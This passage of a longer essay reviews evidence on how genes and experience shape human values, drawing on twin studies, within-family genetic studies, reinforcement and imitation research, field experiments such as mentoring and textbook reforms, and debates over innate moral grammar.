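Twins alone can't show whether children resemble their parents because of genes or upbringing. In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath therefore studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 together with most of their parents. A child gets half of her genes from each parent, so genes alone should produce a parent-child correlation of about ½*a*². Any resemblance beyond that suggests the parent influenced the child in some other way.

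Parents and children did not have very similar values, with correlations from about zero to 0.24, depending on the value. Averaged over eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, and the parents' influence through the environment for 1%. Another 7% came from shared influences on the twins that did not come from their parents, perhaps mutual friends, and 65% came from environments the twins did not share. The study found no genetic influence on how much the children valued security.

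The 1% is a little misleading, because shares of variance are squared effects. For benevolence, the estimates of Kandler and colleagues imply a mother-child correlation of about 0.19, with 0.09 from genes and 0.10 from the mother's influence. Squaring 0.10 gives 0.01, or 1% of the variance, yet her influence would account for about half of the resemblance. The estimate of that influence was only borderline statistically significant. Parents may also affect two children in the same home differently, and the model counts such effects as non-shared.

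The Israeli study provides some evidence that family background matters. Children from religious families valued conservation more and openness less than other children did, and seven-year-olds don't choose their family's religion. Their parents' genes might explain part of this difference, but the prayers and dietary rules they grow up with probably have some effect too.

Parents also seem to have more influence on some outlooks than on others. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied 1,440 German families with twins in their teens or twenties. Authoritarianism, roughly a preference for obedience and established customs, passed from parents to children both genetically and through the home. The researchers did not find that the home environment parents provide reliably influenced the belief that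 some groups should dominate others.

These results count against the strictest biological account, on which genes explain all the remaining differences between individuals in one society. The identical twins in the study of eight values had the same genes and parents, yet their answers correlated between 0.19 and 0.50. Unreliable answers are part of the reason these correlations fall short of 1. After Kandler and colleagues corrected for this unreliability, the average genetic share rose to 37%, but half of the variance was still non-shared.

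### Religion and moral outlook

Identical twins raised in different homes provide a more direct test. If their homes are no more alike than those of two strangers, *c*² drops out of the first equation and their correlation directly estimates heritability. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values* (Waller, Kojetin and colleagues, 1990) compared 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs raised apart, along with a larger number raised together. Genes accounted for about half of the variance on each of five measures of religious interests and values.

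Genes seem to explain more of the differences in religiousness among adults than among adolescents. Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* quotes a study in which twins with an average age of 33 described how religious they were at the time and how religious they had been when growing up. The genetic share rose from 12% in adolescence to 44% in adulthood, while the share from the shared environment fell from 56% to 18%. Memories of adolescence may be unreliable, but Uzefovsky and colleagues report that a study that followed twins over time also found an increase in the genetic share, from 29% to 41%. This is probably because teenagers go to their parents' church and adults decide for themselves whether to go. The genetic share doesn't rise with age for every outlook, though. Kandler, Instinske and Bell had predicted that genes would matter more to authoritarianism in older twins, but found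 no reliable change.

In the news report *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), the psychologist Timothy Bates describes results from 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. The twins answered questions about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Commitment to everyone's well-being, without favoring anyone, had a heritability of 58%. Willingness to harm some people for the greater good had a heritability of 42%, and largely different genes influenced the two attitudes. Growing up in the same home made little difference to either.

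Ruth and her brother differed on something close to the first of these attitudes. Both heard the argument for helping strangers in Malawi, but only Ruth felt that distance didn't matter. If Bates is right, they may have reacted differently partly because they inherited different genes. That would be a problem for the claim that reason is the only source of values, unless the genes work by making some people better at reasoning.

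Results for moral intuitions are less consistent. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested Australian twins on concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and found no evidence that these were heritable. Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, replied that their first questionnaire was too short and too poor to show whether they were. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) reports consistent genetic effects on answers to moral dilemmas. In *Born to Fear the Machine?*, a twin study mainly about attitudes to robots and AI, concern for authority had a heritability of 23%, while concern for purity showed no genetic effect. Whether researchers find a moral outlook heritable seems to depend a good deal on how they measure it.

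### What the equations assume

The equations hold only if identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the value. But identical twins may spend more time together, share more friends and copy each other more. If 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.45 in the worked example came from their influence on each other, the correlation without that influence would be 0.40, and the estimated heritability would fall from 40% to 30%.

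Card, Rothstein and Yi show how large this problem can be, though for pay rather than values. They used earnings records for 44,500 pairs of American twins. Some firms pay all their workers more than other firms do, and the advantage of working for such a firm appeared to be 21% heritable. But twins of the same sex were about twice as likely as other same-sex siblings to work for the same firm. When the researchers excluded pairs at the same firm, the estimate fell to 7%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Twins who join the same church or talk politics every week could inflate estimates of the heritability of values in the same way.

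*Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), which describes more than 100 sets of separated twins and triplets, reports that identical twins raised apart were about as alike in their social attitudes as those raised together. This is some evidence that mutual influence doesn't explain most of the resemblance, since separation should then have reduced it. But twins raised apart are rare, and adoptive homes may be more alike than homes in general.

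The equations also assume that parents pair up at random with respect to the value. When that assumption is false, the error usually runs in the opposite direction. Kandler, Instinske and Bell cite a meta-analysis in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58. If both parents carry genes that incline people to conservatism, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes. Identical twins can't become any more alike genetically, so the gap between the two kinds of twin shrinks. If the fraternal twins in the worked example shared 55% of the relevant genes, the same correlations would mean a heritability of 44% and almost no shared environment.

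Most studies also rely on what people report about themselves, and careless answers make twins look less alike, which inflates the estimate for non-shared environment. Kandler, Instinske and Bell describe earlier research on authoritarianism that combined twins' own ratings with ratings by people who knew them, and corrected for errors in both. Identical twins then correlated at 0.88 and fraternal twins at 0.60. By the equations, 56% of the differences were genetic, 32% came from shared environment and only 12% from non-shared environment.

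The hardest problem is that genes can affect values through the environment. Uzefovsky and colleagues give the example of a naturally curious girl whose parents and teachers encourage her curiosity, so that she comes to value new ideas more. Likewise, a tall boy may get picked for the basketball team and learn there to care about winning. His identical twin is just as tall and probably gets picked too, so the whole process appears as genetic in the equations, even though coaches and teammates taught both boys to care. A heritability of 40% is therefore consistent with a great deal of training.

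Parents can also give a child both genes and surroundings that favor the same value, as when devout parents raise a child in a home where the family prays often. The basic twin equations count this overlap as shared environment. In studies of wider families, researchers can mistake culture for genes. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that if children learned from both parents in a way that mimicked genetic inheritance, researchers would need data on adopted or separated relatives to tell the two apart.

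### Evidence from DNA

Twin studies infer the influence of genes without examining DNA. Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with more of a trait. These studies can also mislead, because a variant may be more common in families that raise their children differently. Within-family studies, such as those described in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, avoid this problem because chance determines which of a parent's variants each child inherits. If children with a variant tend to have more of the trait than their siblings without it, family background can't be the reason.

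No large genetic association study of values seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest is Schwaba and colleagues (2026), *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*, which covers five broad personality traits in samples of 611,037 to 1.14 million people. Common variants explained between 4.8% and 9.3% of the variance in each trait. Twin and family studies put the heritability of the same traits at 30% to 50%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Genetic variants linked to human personality have been identified*. Rare variants, which genetic association studies mostly miss, may explain part of the gap, and twin studies may also overestimate heritability. Comparisons within families showed that upbringing had barely distorted the results, whereas it does distort results for many other social traits.

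It is unclear whether values would resemble personality in this respect. Schermer and colleagues found that the two often share genetic influences. For example, people who valued self-direction tended to have independent personalities, apparently mainly for genetic reasons. Values may therefore be heritable partly because temperament is.

There is a little more direct evidence for politics. *The genetic architecture of economic and political preferences* estimated that measured variants could in principle account for about half of the heritability found in twin and family studies, with many genes each having a small effect. PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* reports that siblings with more of the variants associated with education and intelligence tend to be more liberal. Defenders of reason might take this as a sign that better reasoners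 reach different values, but the researcher cautions that the variants may affect politics in some other way.

### Heritable, innate and universal

Heritability is the genetic variance in a trait divided by the total variance, so for a trait that doesn't vary, such as having a heart, it would be zero divided by zero. The number of fingers varies slightly, but most people with fewer than ten have probably had an accident, so its heritability should be low even though genes build the hand. Love of one's children could likewise have a low heritability and still be inherited.

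A value can also be heritable without being innate. An innate value develops without any experience of its object. People may differ in how much they care about chess partly because they inherited different amounts of patience or different memories for patterns, but people with the same genes would not care about chess if they lived in a country without it.

A heritable value can still change. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) found that political ideology was heritable but that environmental influences explained how it changed over time. Heritability can also vary with circumstances. *Genetic influence on political interest is stronger in high-income families* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which genes had more influence on adolescents' interest in politics if their families were wealthier.

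Twin studies can't explain the values people share, because correlations ignore averages. If a school persuaded every child to rate kindness one point higher, the twin correlations would stay the same. In the study by Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, parents and children both rated benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. Parents may teach all children this ranking, as the researchers suggest, or children may inherit it, and heritability estimates can't show which.

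For the same reason, heritability within a population doesn't explain why one population differs from another. Card and colleagues cite an average heritability of 77% for the height of 17-year-old boys. Yet young men in many countries are much taller than their great-grandfathers. Genes cannot have changed that much in three generations, so the increase came mainly from better food and health. Likewise, if people in one country value tradition more than people in another, the whole difference could come from upbringing, even if genes explained most of the differences within each country.

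## How does experience train values into people?

Psychologists and anthropologists have described several ways that upbringing could lead people in one country to value tradition more than people in another. Children may repeat what earns them rewards, imitate adults, adopt the rules of the people around them, or go along with the majority. All of these can also change people's behavior without changing their values, so a study that measured only behavior may not show whether values changed.

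### Reinforcement

A reinforcer is anything that makes a person or animal more likely to repeat the behavior that led to it. Suppose four-year-old Maya lets her brother use her crayons, and her father praises her. In a simple mathematical model of learning, Maya attaches a number, *V*, to sharing, which represents how rewarding she expects it to be. Each time she shares, she updates the number:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*R* − *V*)

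Here *R* is the reward she receives, and *α* is her learning rate, between 0 and 1. The difference *R* − *V* is the prediction error, the amount by which the reward exceeds or falls short of what she expected. If *V* starts at 0, praise is worth 1 and her learning rate is 0.2, the first three occasions go like this:

| Occasion | *V* before | Prediction error | Change (0.2 × error) | *V* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
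| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.488 |

Each round of praise moves *V* a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, so each increase is smaller than the last. As *V* rises, Maya becomes more likely to share.

So far, sharing is only a means of getting praise. Cushman (2013) distinguishes two ways of choosing, which helps explain how this could change. People sometimes choose by predicting what an action will lead to and judging how good that outcome would be. If Maya decides this way, she has no reason to share once her father leaves the room. But people also attach value directly to actions. Maya's *V* is attached to sharing itself and contains no record of why sharing was rewarding, so she may feel like sharing even when she knows nobody will praise her.

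A 2012 experiment by Cushman and colleagues suggests how strong such feelings can be. Participants who performed pretend acts of violence, such as shooting an experimenter with a fake gun, had a stronger physical stress response than people who only watched. They knew the acts would do no harm, so they seem to have been reacting to the acts themselves rather than to any expected outcome.

One difficulty is that learned values fade under the same formula. If the praise stops, *R* is 0, and *V* falls from 0.488 to 0.390 and then to 0.312. Maya will keep sharing only if something else rewards it, perhaps her brother's delight or her own pride. Avoidance lasts longer. A boy who stops lying after a few punishments never discovers that he could now get away with it, so no experience lowers his aversion. This may partly explain why people still follow some prohibitions after the parents who taught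 them have died.

A high *V* is also not yet a value in the sense of a lasting concern. A man may fasten his seat belt out of habit without caring about seat belts. Reinforcement better explains a final value when the person defends the action, makes sacrifices for it and minds when others don't do it. The man who would rather be unhappy than dishonest values honesty in this way, and childhood praise for being honest may well have begun the process.

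In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who did most to explain behavior by reinforcement, argued that to call something good is to report that it reinforces behavior. On this view, "you ought to tell the truth" means roughly that if other people's approval reinforces your behavior, telling the truth will bring you approval.

Smokers present a problem for Skinner's view. Nicotine reinforces a smoker's habit dozens of times a week, yet she may sincerely call cigarettes bad. Skinner could reply that coughing, fear of illness and her friends' disapproval also affect what she says. But he would then have to explain why these weaker influences determine her opinion of cigarettes but not whether she smokes.

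Skinner also accepted that natural selection explains why things such as food reinforce behavior. The learning rule needs some *R* to start. Someone who holds that values come only from learning can start from bodily pleasures and argue that babies come to enjoy approval because it so often accompanies food and comfort.

### Learning from how moral choices turn out

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) tested whether people learn from the results of moral choices in a similar way. In four experiments, 2,328 participants read realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one option and weighing costs and benefits favored the other. An everyday example is whether to tell a friend the truth about their bad cooking. After each choice, participants read about the outcome. For a randomly chosen half, cost-benefit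 choices always turned out well overall and rule-following choices badly. For the other half, it was the reverse.

The first experiment had 387 participants, who each made 13 choices. In the group where weighing costs and benefits turned out well, the share of people choosing that way rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last. In the group where following rules turned out well, it fell from 56% to 44%. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about half a standard deviation in their willingness to accept harm to some people for the greater good. (About two-thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average.) Reading how 13 choices turned out shifted this attitude, even though much the same attitude was partly heritable in Bates's twin study.

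The effect on donations of real money was smaller. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two medical charities. One promoted trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supported conventional research. Participants for whom weighing costs and benefits had worked gave the first charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73. In the third experiment, with 834 people, the difference in donations across all participants was not statistically significant.

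Both experiments showed clearer effects among participants who seemed to have learned about rules and cost-benefit reasoning in general, not just about whether acting works out better than doing nothing. In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested these participants again about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study by other people. The participants' attitudes and donations still differed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the first researchers wanted.

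In this model, *R* is the participant's own judgment of how right the decision was, so participants can learn from bad endings only if they already care about the people in the story. They learned which way of deciding served the concerns they brought with them. The second experiment supports this reading. Participants changed their estimates of which choices would turn out well, but Maier and colleagues found no sign that they had come to feel differently about imagined acts such as firing a prop gun. The experiments seem to have trained instrumental values. Years of similar experience might do more, but nobody has tested that.

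Lieder has since studied what people pay attention to when they learn from outcomes. People who attend to how their past actions affected distant others learn to consider those others more, according to *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk on this work. Ruth might also have come to care about the clinic in Malawi this way, by first sending a little money and then reading about the patients it helped.

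### Imitation

Albert Bandura showed that children learn a great deal by watching others, as well as from their own rewards. In 1961, he and two colleagues had nursery-school children watch an adult punch an inflatable doll, hit it with a mallet and shout unusual phrases. When the children were later left with a similar doll, many of them copied the blows and the phrases, though nobody had rewarded them for it.

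In 1965 Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. At the end, the adult got sweets and praise, a scolding, or neither. Children who saw the scolding copied the attack less. But when Bandura offered all the children treats for showing him what the adult had done, the difference disappeared, because the children who had held back had learned the blows as well as the others. He concluded that people learn by observation, and that rewards mainly affect whether they use what they have learned.

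Bandura later divided the process into four steps. The learner must pay attention to the behavior, remember it, be able to perform it, and have a motive to do so. Values matter at the last step, which is also the hardest to explain by imitation. A girl who copies a blow has learned how to attack a doll, and perhaps that adults allow it, but she doesn't necessarily value violence.

Generosity is a better test, because a child has to give something up to copy it. In 1970 James Bryan and Nancy Walbek had children watch an adult win prizes in a game and either give some to charity or keep them all. The adult also preached either generosity or greed. How much the children gave depended much more on what the adult did than on what the adult said. Parents who lecture their children about kindness may therefore teach them to talk about it more than to practice it.

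### Taking on a group's rules

Much of what children learn from others takes the form of norms, the rules that members of a group expect each other to follow. People internalize a norm when they come to treat it as their own. In 1958 the psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three ways of going along with other people: compliance, identification, and internalization. A boy learning not to cut in line might at first wait because a teacher is watching (compliance), and later because he admires an older cousin who waits (identification). If he has internalized the rule, he waits even when nobody he knows is there, feels guilty if he pushes in, and gets annoyed when one stranger pushes in front of another.

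Children pick up rules quickly. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues taught two- and three-year-olds a simple new game, then had a puppet play it wrongly. The three-year-olds often protested and told the puppet how to play, although the mistake did them no harm. Adults also learned quickly in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, a set of experiments from 2025 in which participants got feedback on which responses were morally correct according to rules the researchers had made up. Within 30 trials, participants had settled on the responses marked correct. Both studies show people learning what a rule requires, but they could not show whether people would still care about it a year later.

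It is less clear what turns compliance into internalization. Reinforcement may attach value to the act itself, as with Maya's sharing. The psychologist Martin Hoffman emphasized explanation. A parent who says "look, you made her cry" connects the rule with sympathy the child already feels, which should work better than a threat. Family studies tend to support his view, but most are correlational, and considerate parents may also pass on genes that make their children considerate. If Hoffman is right, this kind of training resembles the argument that persuaded Ruth, because both extend an old concern to a new case.

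### Copying the majority

People also copy whatever most others do. After one student in the meat-ethics classes stood up and announced a pledge, the rest of the group seemed readier to make it too. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out in 1985 what such copying would do to a whole population. Let *p* be the share of people who hold some value. If everyone copied one random person, *p* would on average stay the same. In conformist copying, people are disproportionately likely to adopt the more common value, and the share in the next round is:

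*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

*D* is the strength of conformity. When it is 0, people copy others at random. When it is 1, everyone looks at three random people and adopts the value that at least two of them hold.

In a hypothetical village, 60% of people put hospitality to strangers first, the rest put thrift first, and *D* = 0.5. The change after one round is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024, so the share putting hospitality first rises to 62.4%. In a second village, where only 40% start out putting hospitality first, the last term is negative and the share falls to 37.6%. After eight rounds, about 91% of the first village and 9% of the second put hospitality first, though the two villages may have the same genes, climate and intelligence.

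Real people don't all copy in the way this model assumes. In laboratory experiments, some participants follow the majority more than random copying would predict, and others hardly do so at all. People can also go along with a majority in public without sharing its values. But the model explains how neighboring societies can remain different while the people in each stay alike, which individual reinforcement does not explain. Gene-culture theorists add that natural selection may have favored the tendency to conform.

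### A year with a mentor

To find out whether experience changes values outside the laboratory, researchers need to change people's surroundings but not their genes. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues did this in *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018) using Balu und Du, a German program in which volunteers, mostly university students, each spend about one afternoon a week with a child, cooking, visiting the zoo or just talking.

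The researchers recruited 590 families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged about seven to nine. In each family, income was low, neither parent had qualified for university, or a parent was raising the child alone. The researchers randomly chose 212 families to be offered a mentor and used the other 378 as a control group. About three-quarters of the children offered a mentor got one, and those children spent an average of about 92 hours with their mentor over the year.

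The researchers combined three measures into a score for prosociality, roughly a child's concern for and trust in others. Children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and children they didn't know. They also said how much they trusted other people, and their mothers rated how considerate they were. After the year, children whose families had received the offer scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group. Two years later the difference was still 0.22. The program closed the gap between these children and a comparison group from better-off families.

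This is some of the best evidence that experience can change people's values. A value should last and appear in different situations, and this effect lasted two years and appeared both in what children gave away and in what they said about trust. The interviewers did not know which children had been offered a mentor, and the mentors did not know what the researchers were measuring. The mothers' ratings were the weakest result and did not improve significantly. Trust is also partly a belief about how other people behave, and meeting a kind student gives a child new evidence about that.

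Kosse and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the effect came from contact with an unusually prosocial adult and another 20% from spending more time in conversation and shared activities. These estimates fit Bandura's emphasis on models, but they are less certain than the main result because the researchers did not assign the two factors separately. They also found that the program helped most when the child's mother scored low on prosociality.

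### New textbooks in China

Governments try to train values on a much larger scale. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks to shape students' beliefs. Provinces switched in different years, and students who entered high school a year apart could have entirely different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces. They compared the change in attitudes between year groups in provinces that switched with the change over the same years in provinces that did not. This removes lasting differences between provinces and nationwide trends.

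The new books moved several attitudes in the direction the government wanted, by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Students who had used them trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more skeptical of free markets. They did not trust banks, charities or people in general any more than other students did, so the books had not made them more trusting in general. For a typical question, the books persuaded about 8% of the students who would otherwise have disagreed with the government's view.

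The government also wanted students to feel part of a single multi-ethnic nation and to care more about the environment. Changes in national identity were too small to be statistically significant, and concern for the environment fell slightly. Students bought fewer risky investments, but their political activity and their cooperation with ethnic minorities did not clearly change.

Identity and concern for nature, which did not change, are probably the closest things in the survey to final values. The attitudes that changed were largely opinions about how China works, and the new books also contained more facts about that. For example, the word "election" appeared 120 times, up from twice in the old books. Students may have kept their values and applied them to a new picture of their country. But both sets of books came from the same government, so comparing them cannot show how much 12 years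 of Chinese schooling affects a child.

### Germany after reunification

East Germans lived under Communism for about 45 years while West Germans lived in a market economy. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) treated this division as an experiment in how an economic system affects what people want. They used large surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private organizations should provide financial security for groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old.

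In 1997, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that providing financial security was mainly the state's job. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived longer under the two systems. About a third of the difference arose because the East had become poorer and so gained more from redistribution, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006). That part may reflect self-interest rather than a change in values.

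The researchers expected the two populations to converge within 20 to 40 years. But in 2017, East Germans still gave the state more responsibility than West Germans did, and on most of the questions the gap had barely narrowed since 2002. On two of the five questions, even people born after reunification answered differently depending on whether their parents had lived in the East.

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, point out that the two populations were not alike to begin with. Social and economic data from before the Second World War already differ along the later border, the occupying armies treated the two sides differently, and about a fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who left disliked state control more than those who stayed, some of the difference is due to who moved. The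 larger gap among older people still suggests that living under each system had an effect, but it could also reflect differences from before the division.

### Rice farmers and wheat farmers

How people make a living may train their values without anyone intending it. Traditional rice farming takes about twice as much labor as wheat farming and depends on shared irrigation, so rice farmers need their neighbors more. This might make them more collectivistic, meaning more bound to close relationships and less focused on themselves. Talhelm and Dong (2024) tested this in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, which studied two state farms 56 kilometers apart in northern China. The government founded the farms in the 1950s and sent people to each with little regard for their background. One farm could grow rice because it lay low enough to irrigate from the Yellow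 River.

The researchers tested 234 farmers, most of whom had grown up on the farms. When drawing circles for themselves and their relatives, the rice farmers inflated their own circle less than the wheat farmers did. In imaginary business deals, they favored a friend over a stranger who had behaved the same way, and the gap was about $24 larger than among the wheat farmers. They also more often grouped objects by how they go together (a rabbit with a carrot) than by category (a rabbit with a cat). The correlations with living on the rice farm were between 0.15 and 0.18.

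Over a third of the participants on the rice farm had grown no rice that year, because the farm rotates its fields to save water. Their results were similar to those of their neighbors. This suggests that the difference had become part of the community's norms, and that people could maintain it without working in flooded fields.

The historical records make it unlikely that people chose the farm that suited their character, but the evidence is fairly thin. Talhelm and Dong did not register their analysis in advance or sample farmers at random, and the difference in grouping objects appeared only after they adjusted for things such as age. The more basic problem is that there was only one farm of each kind, so a popular manager or an old quarrel on one farm could produce a difference unrelated to rice. Of the three tasks, the business deals come closest to measuring a value, and the largest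 difference in that task was that rice farmers punished a dishonest stranger more harshly.

### Economic games in small societies

Comparing many societies avoids the problem of comparing only two, though researchers cannot control who lives where. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from the ultimatum game in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner, who can accept the offer, or reject it and leave both with nothing.

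Average offers ranged from about 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who live mostly in independent family groups, to about 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who work in large crews and divide the catch by strict rules. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half. The researchers connected this with a custom in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to repay it. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more and relied more on cooperation outside the family, while an individual's age, sex or wealth predicted little.

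Trade may teach people to be fair to strangers, but these are correlations, and people who are already fair may also find it easier to trade. Players may also have been following a local rule for a situation that the game reminded them of. Research on children supports a role for learning. When Bailey House and colleagues compared six societies in 2013, younger children in all six gave up something to benefit another child at similar rates. From middle childhood on, children increasingly resembled the adults of their own society. An inherited difference that appears only at that age could produce the same pattern, but social learning is the simpler explanation.

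### Why twin studies find so little of this

The evidence that mentors, schools and economic systems can change what people care about may seem to contradict the twin studies, in which the shared environment accounted for little of the differences between children's values.

Most of the answer is that twin studies divide up differences between people, usually within one society. Suppose that a share *q* of families gets some influence that raises a value by *d* standard deviations in both twins. It adds *d*²*q*(1 − *q*) to the variance. The mentoring trial's effect of 0.27 standard deviations would appear like this:

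| Families offered a mentor for both twins | Rise in the population's average | Variance due to mentoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 0.14 standard deviations | Just under 2% |
| All | 0.27 standard deviations | 0% |

Mentoring changes the population most when every family gets it, but a twin study would then detect no effect, because twin studies measure only what explains differences between people. The same would be true of a national curriculum, or of rice farming if all the twins in the study lived on rice farms.

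In the middle row, an effect that researchers would be pleased to find in a trial accounts for less than 2% of the variance, because variance depends on the square of the effect. Several such influences could operate in a population while the effect of the shared environment still looked small.

Training also counts as non-shared environment when only one twin gets it, for example from a mentor, a devout best friend or an inspiring coach.

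The twin results still limit what a defender of learning can claim. For most values, twins raised together hardly resemble each other more than their genes predict, so ordinary differences between homes in the same society do not have large and lasting effects on most values. Religion among adolescents and authoritarianism are exceptions. A child who moved to the house next door might therefore grow up with much the same values, even though moving to a distant society could lead to very different ones.

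## Are there values that genes cannot specify or experience cannot teach?

Twin studies and field experiments measure what genes and upbringing contribute in particular populations, but two arguments, if sound, apply to people everywhere. One is that children draw moral distinctions they could not have learned from their limited experience. The other is that genes cannot attach feelings directly to ideas that each person has to learn, such as death or family.

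### Moral grammar

John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, bases the first argument on the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument about language. Children can turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" If they did this by moving the first "is" to the front, they would also turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?", but they hardly ever make this mistake. Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences of the right kind to learn the correct rule from experience, so they must be born expecting grammar to work in certain ways. Philosophers call this a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, where the stimulus is the experience a child has to learn from.

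Mikhail's moral examples involve a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. About nine in ten people accept turning the trolley and about one in ten accept pushing the man, but most can't give a reason that explains the difference. Mikhail thinks they unconsciously follow a "moral grammar", a set of rules that are stricter about harm as a means than about harm as a foreseen side effect.

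His argument that part of this grammar is innate runs roughly as follows:

1. Young children distinguish harm that someone intended from harm that they only foresaw, and harmful acts from failures to act, even in cases unlike any they have met.
2. To do this, they must be applying rules that contain those distinctions.
3. Their experience could not have taught them those rules. Most parents can't state the distinctions, and the scolding a child receives fits simpler rules just as well, such as "don't do anything that ends with someone getting hurt".
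4. If children know rules that experience could not have taught them, part of that knowledge is innate.
5. So part of the structure of moral judgment is innate.

To apply such rules, children also have to work out what people intend. By pulling one lever, the bystander saves five people and kills one, and the movement doesn't reveal which effect was the goal. In *Presumed Innocent*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) suggest that people start by presuming good intentions, so they take the rescue to be the goal and the death to be a side effect. That presumption might be innate too, but children could also learn it by living among people who mostly mean well.

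The evidence for premise 1 is mixed. In 2010 Sandra Pellizzoni and colleagues found that even three- to five-year-olds tended to accept diverting the danger and reject pushing the victim. But pushing also involves physical contact, and the children may have been reacting to that.

Other research suggests that concern with intentions develops slowly. Between the ages of four and eight, children increasingly judge people more by their intentions and less by the outcomes. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, found that children consider intentions when judging how naughty someone was before they do so when judging how much punishment the person deserves. This looks more like gradual learning than like a grammar that is complete from the start. This evidence isn't decisive, though, because inherited traits can also appear late, as puberty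 does.

Adults differ as well. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the weight people give to intentions varies with the kind of wrong, the relationship between the people involved and the culture. When Clark Barrett and colleagues compared ten societies in 2016, people in Los Angeles judged deliberate harm much more harshly than accidents, while on the Fijian island of Yasawa the difference was small. This may be partly because some Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's minds. Kupfer and colleagues propose that people everywhere are able to take intentions into account and do so when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

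Mikhail could reasonably answer that languages differ too, and that Chomsky's theory allows for this by letting experience settle some details of an innate grammar. But that would mean moral values depend partly on experience.

### Learning a narrow rule from a few examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols, with Kumar and colleagues, challenges premise 3 in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. They argue that children can learn to distinguish acting from allowing by a kind of statistical inference they also use to learn words. If someone points to three Dalmatians and calls each one a "fep", a child will probably conclude that "fep" means Dalmatian rather than dog, because if it meant dog, it would be an odd coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians.

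Suppose four-year-old Maya is trying to work out a household rule about messes. A narrow rule forbids making a mess and covers 4 things she might do in a typical day. A broader rule also forbids leaving a mess somebody else made, which brings the total to 10. Her father has told her off five times, always for a mess she made herself.

If he picks his examples at random from the cases the rule covers, each particular example has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the broad one. Every example that fits both rules therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by 10/4, or 2.5. Psychologists call this the size principle.

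| Examples that fit both rules | Calculation | Odds in favor of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/4 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | (10/4)² | About 6 to 1 |
| 3 | (10/4)³ | About 16 to 1 |
| 4 | (10/4)⁴ | About 39 to 1 |
| 5 | (10/4)⁵ | About 98 to 1 |

In the table, Maya starts out considering the two rules equally likely. Even if she had started out thinking the broad rule ten times as likely, she should favor the narrow one by about 10 to 1 after five examples. Nobody has to tell her that she may leave her brother's mess, because she can infer this from never getting into trouble for it. A single scolding from her father for leaving it would rule out the narrow rule.

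The result depends on how parents choose their examples. A father may not notice that Maya walked past her brother's mess. If he overlooked half of such cases, five examples would favor the narrow rule by only about 16 to 1. That is still strong evidence from five scoldings, and most children get far more. From observations of families at home, Martin Hoffman estimated that parents try to change a young child's behavior every six to nine minutes, or about 50 times a day. In transcripts of adults talking to small children, Nichols and colleagues found that nearly all the relevant corrections concerned something the child had done, not something the child had let happen.

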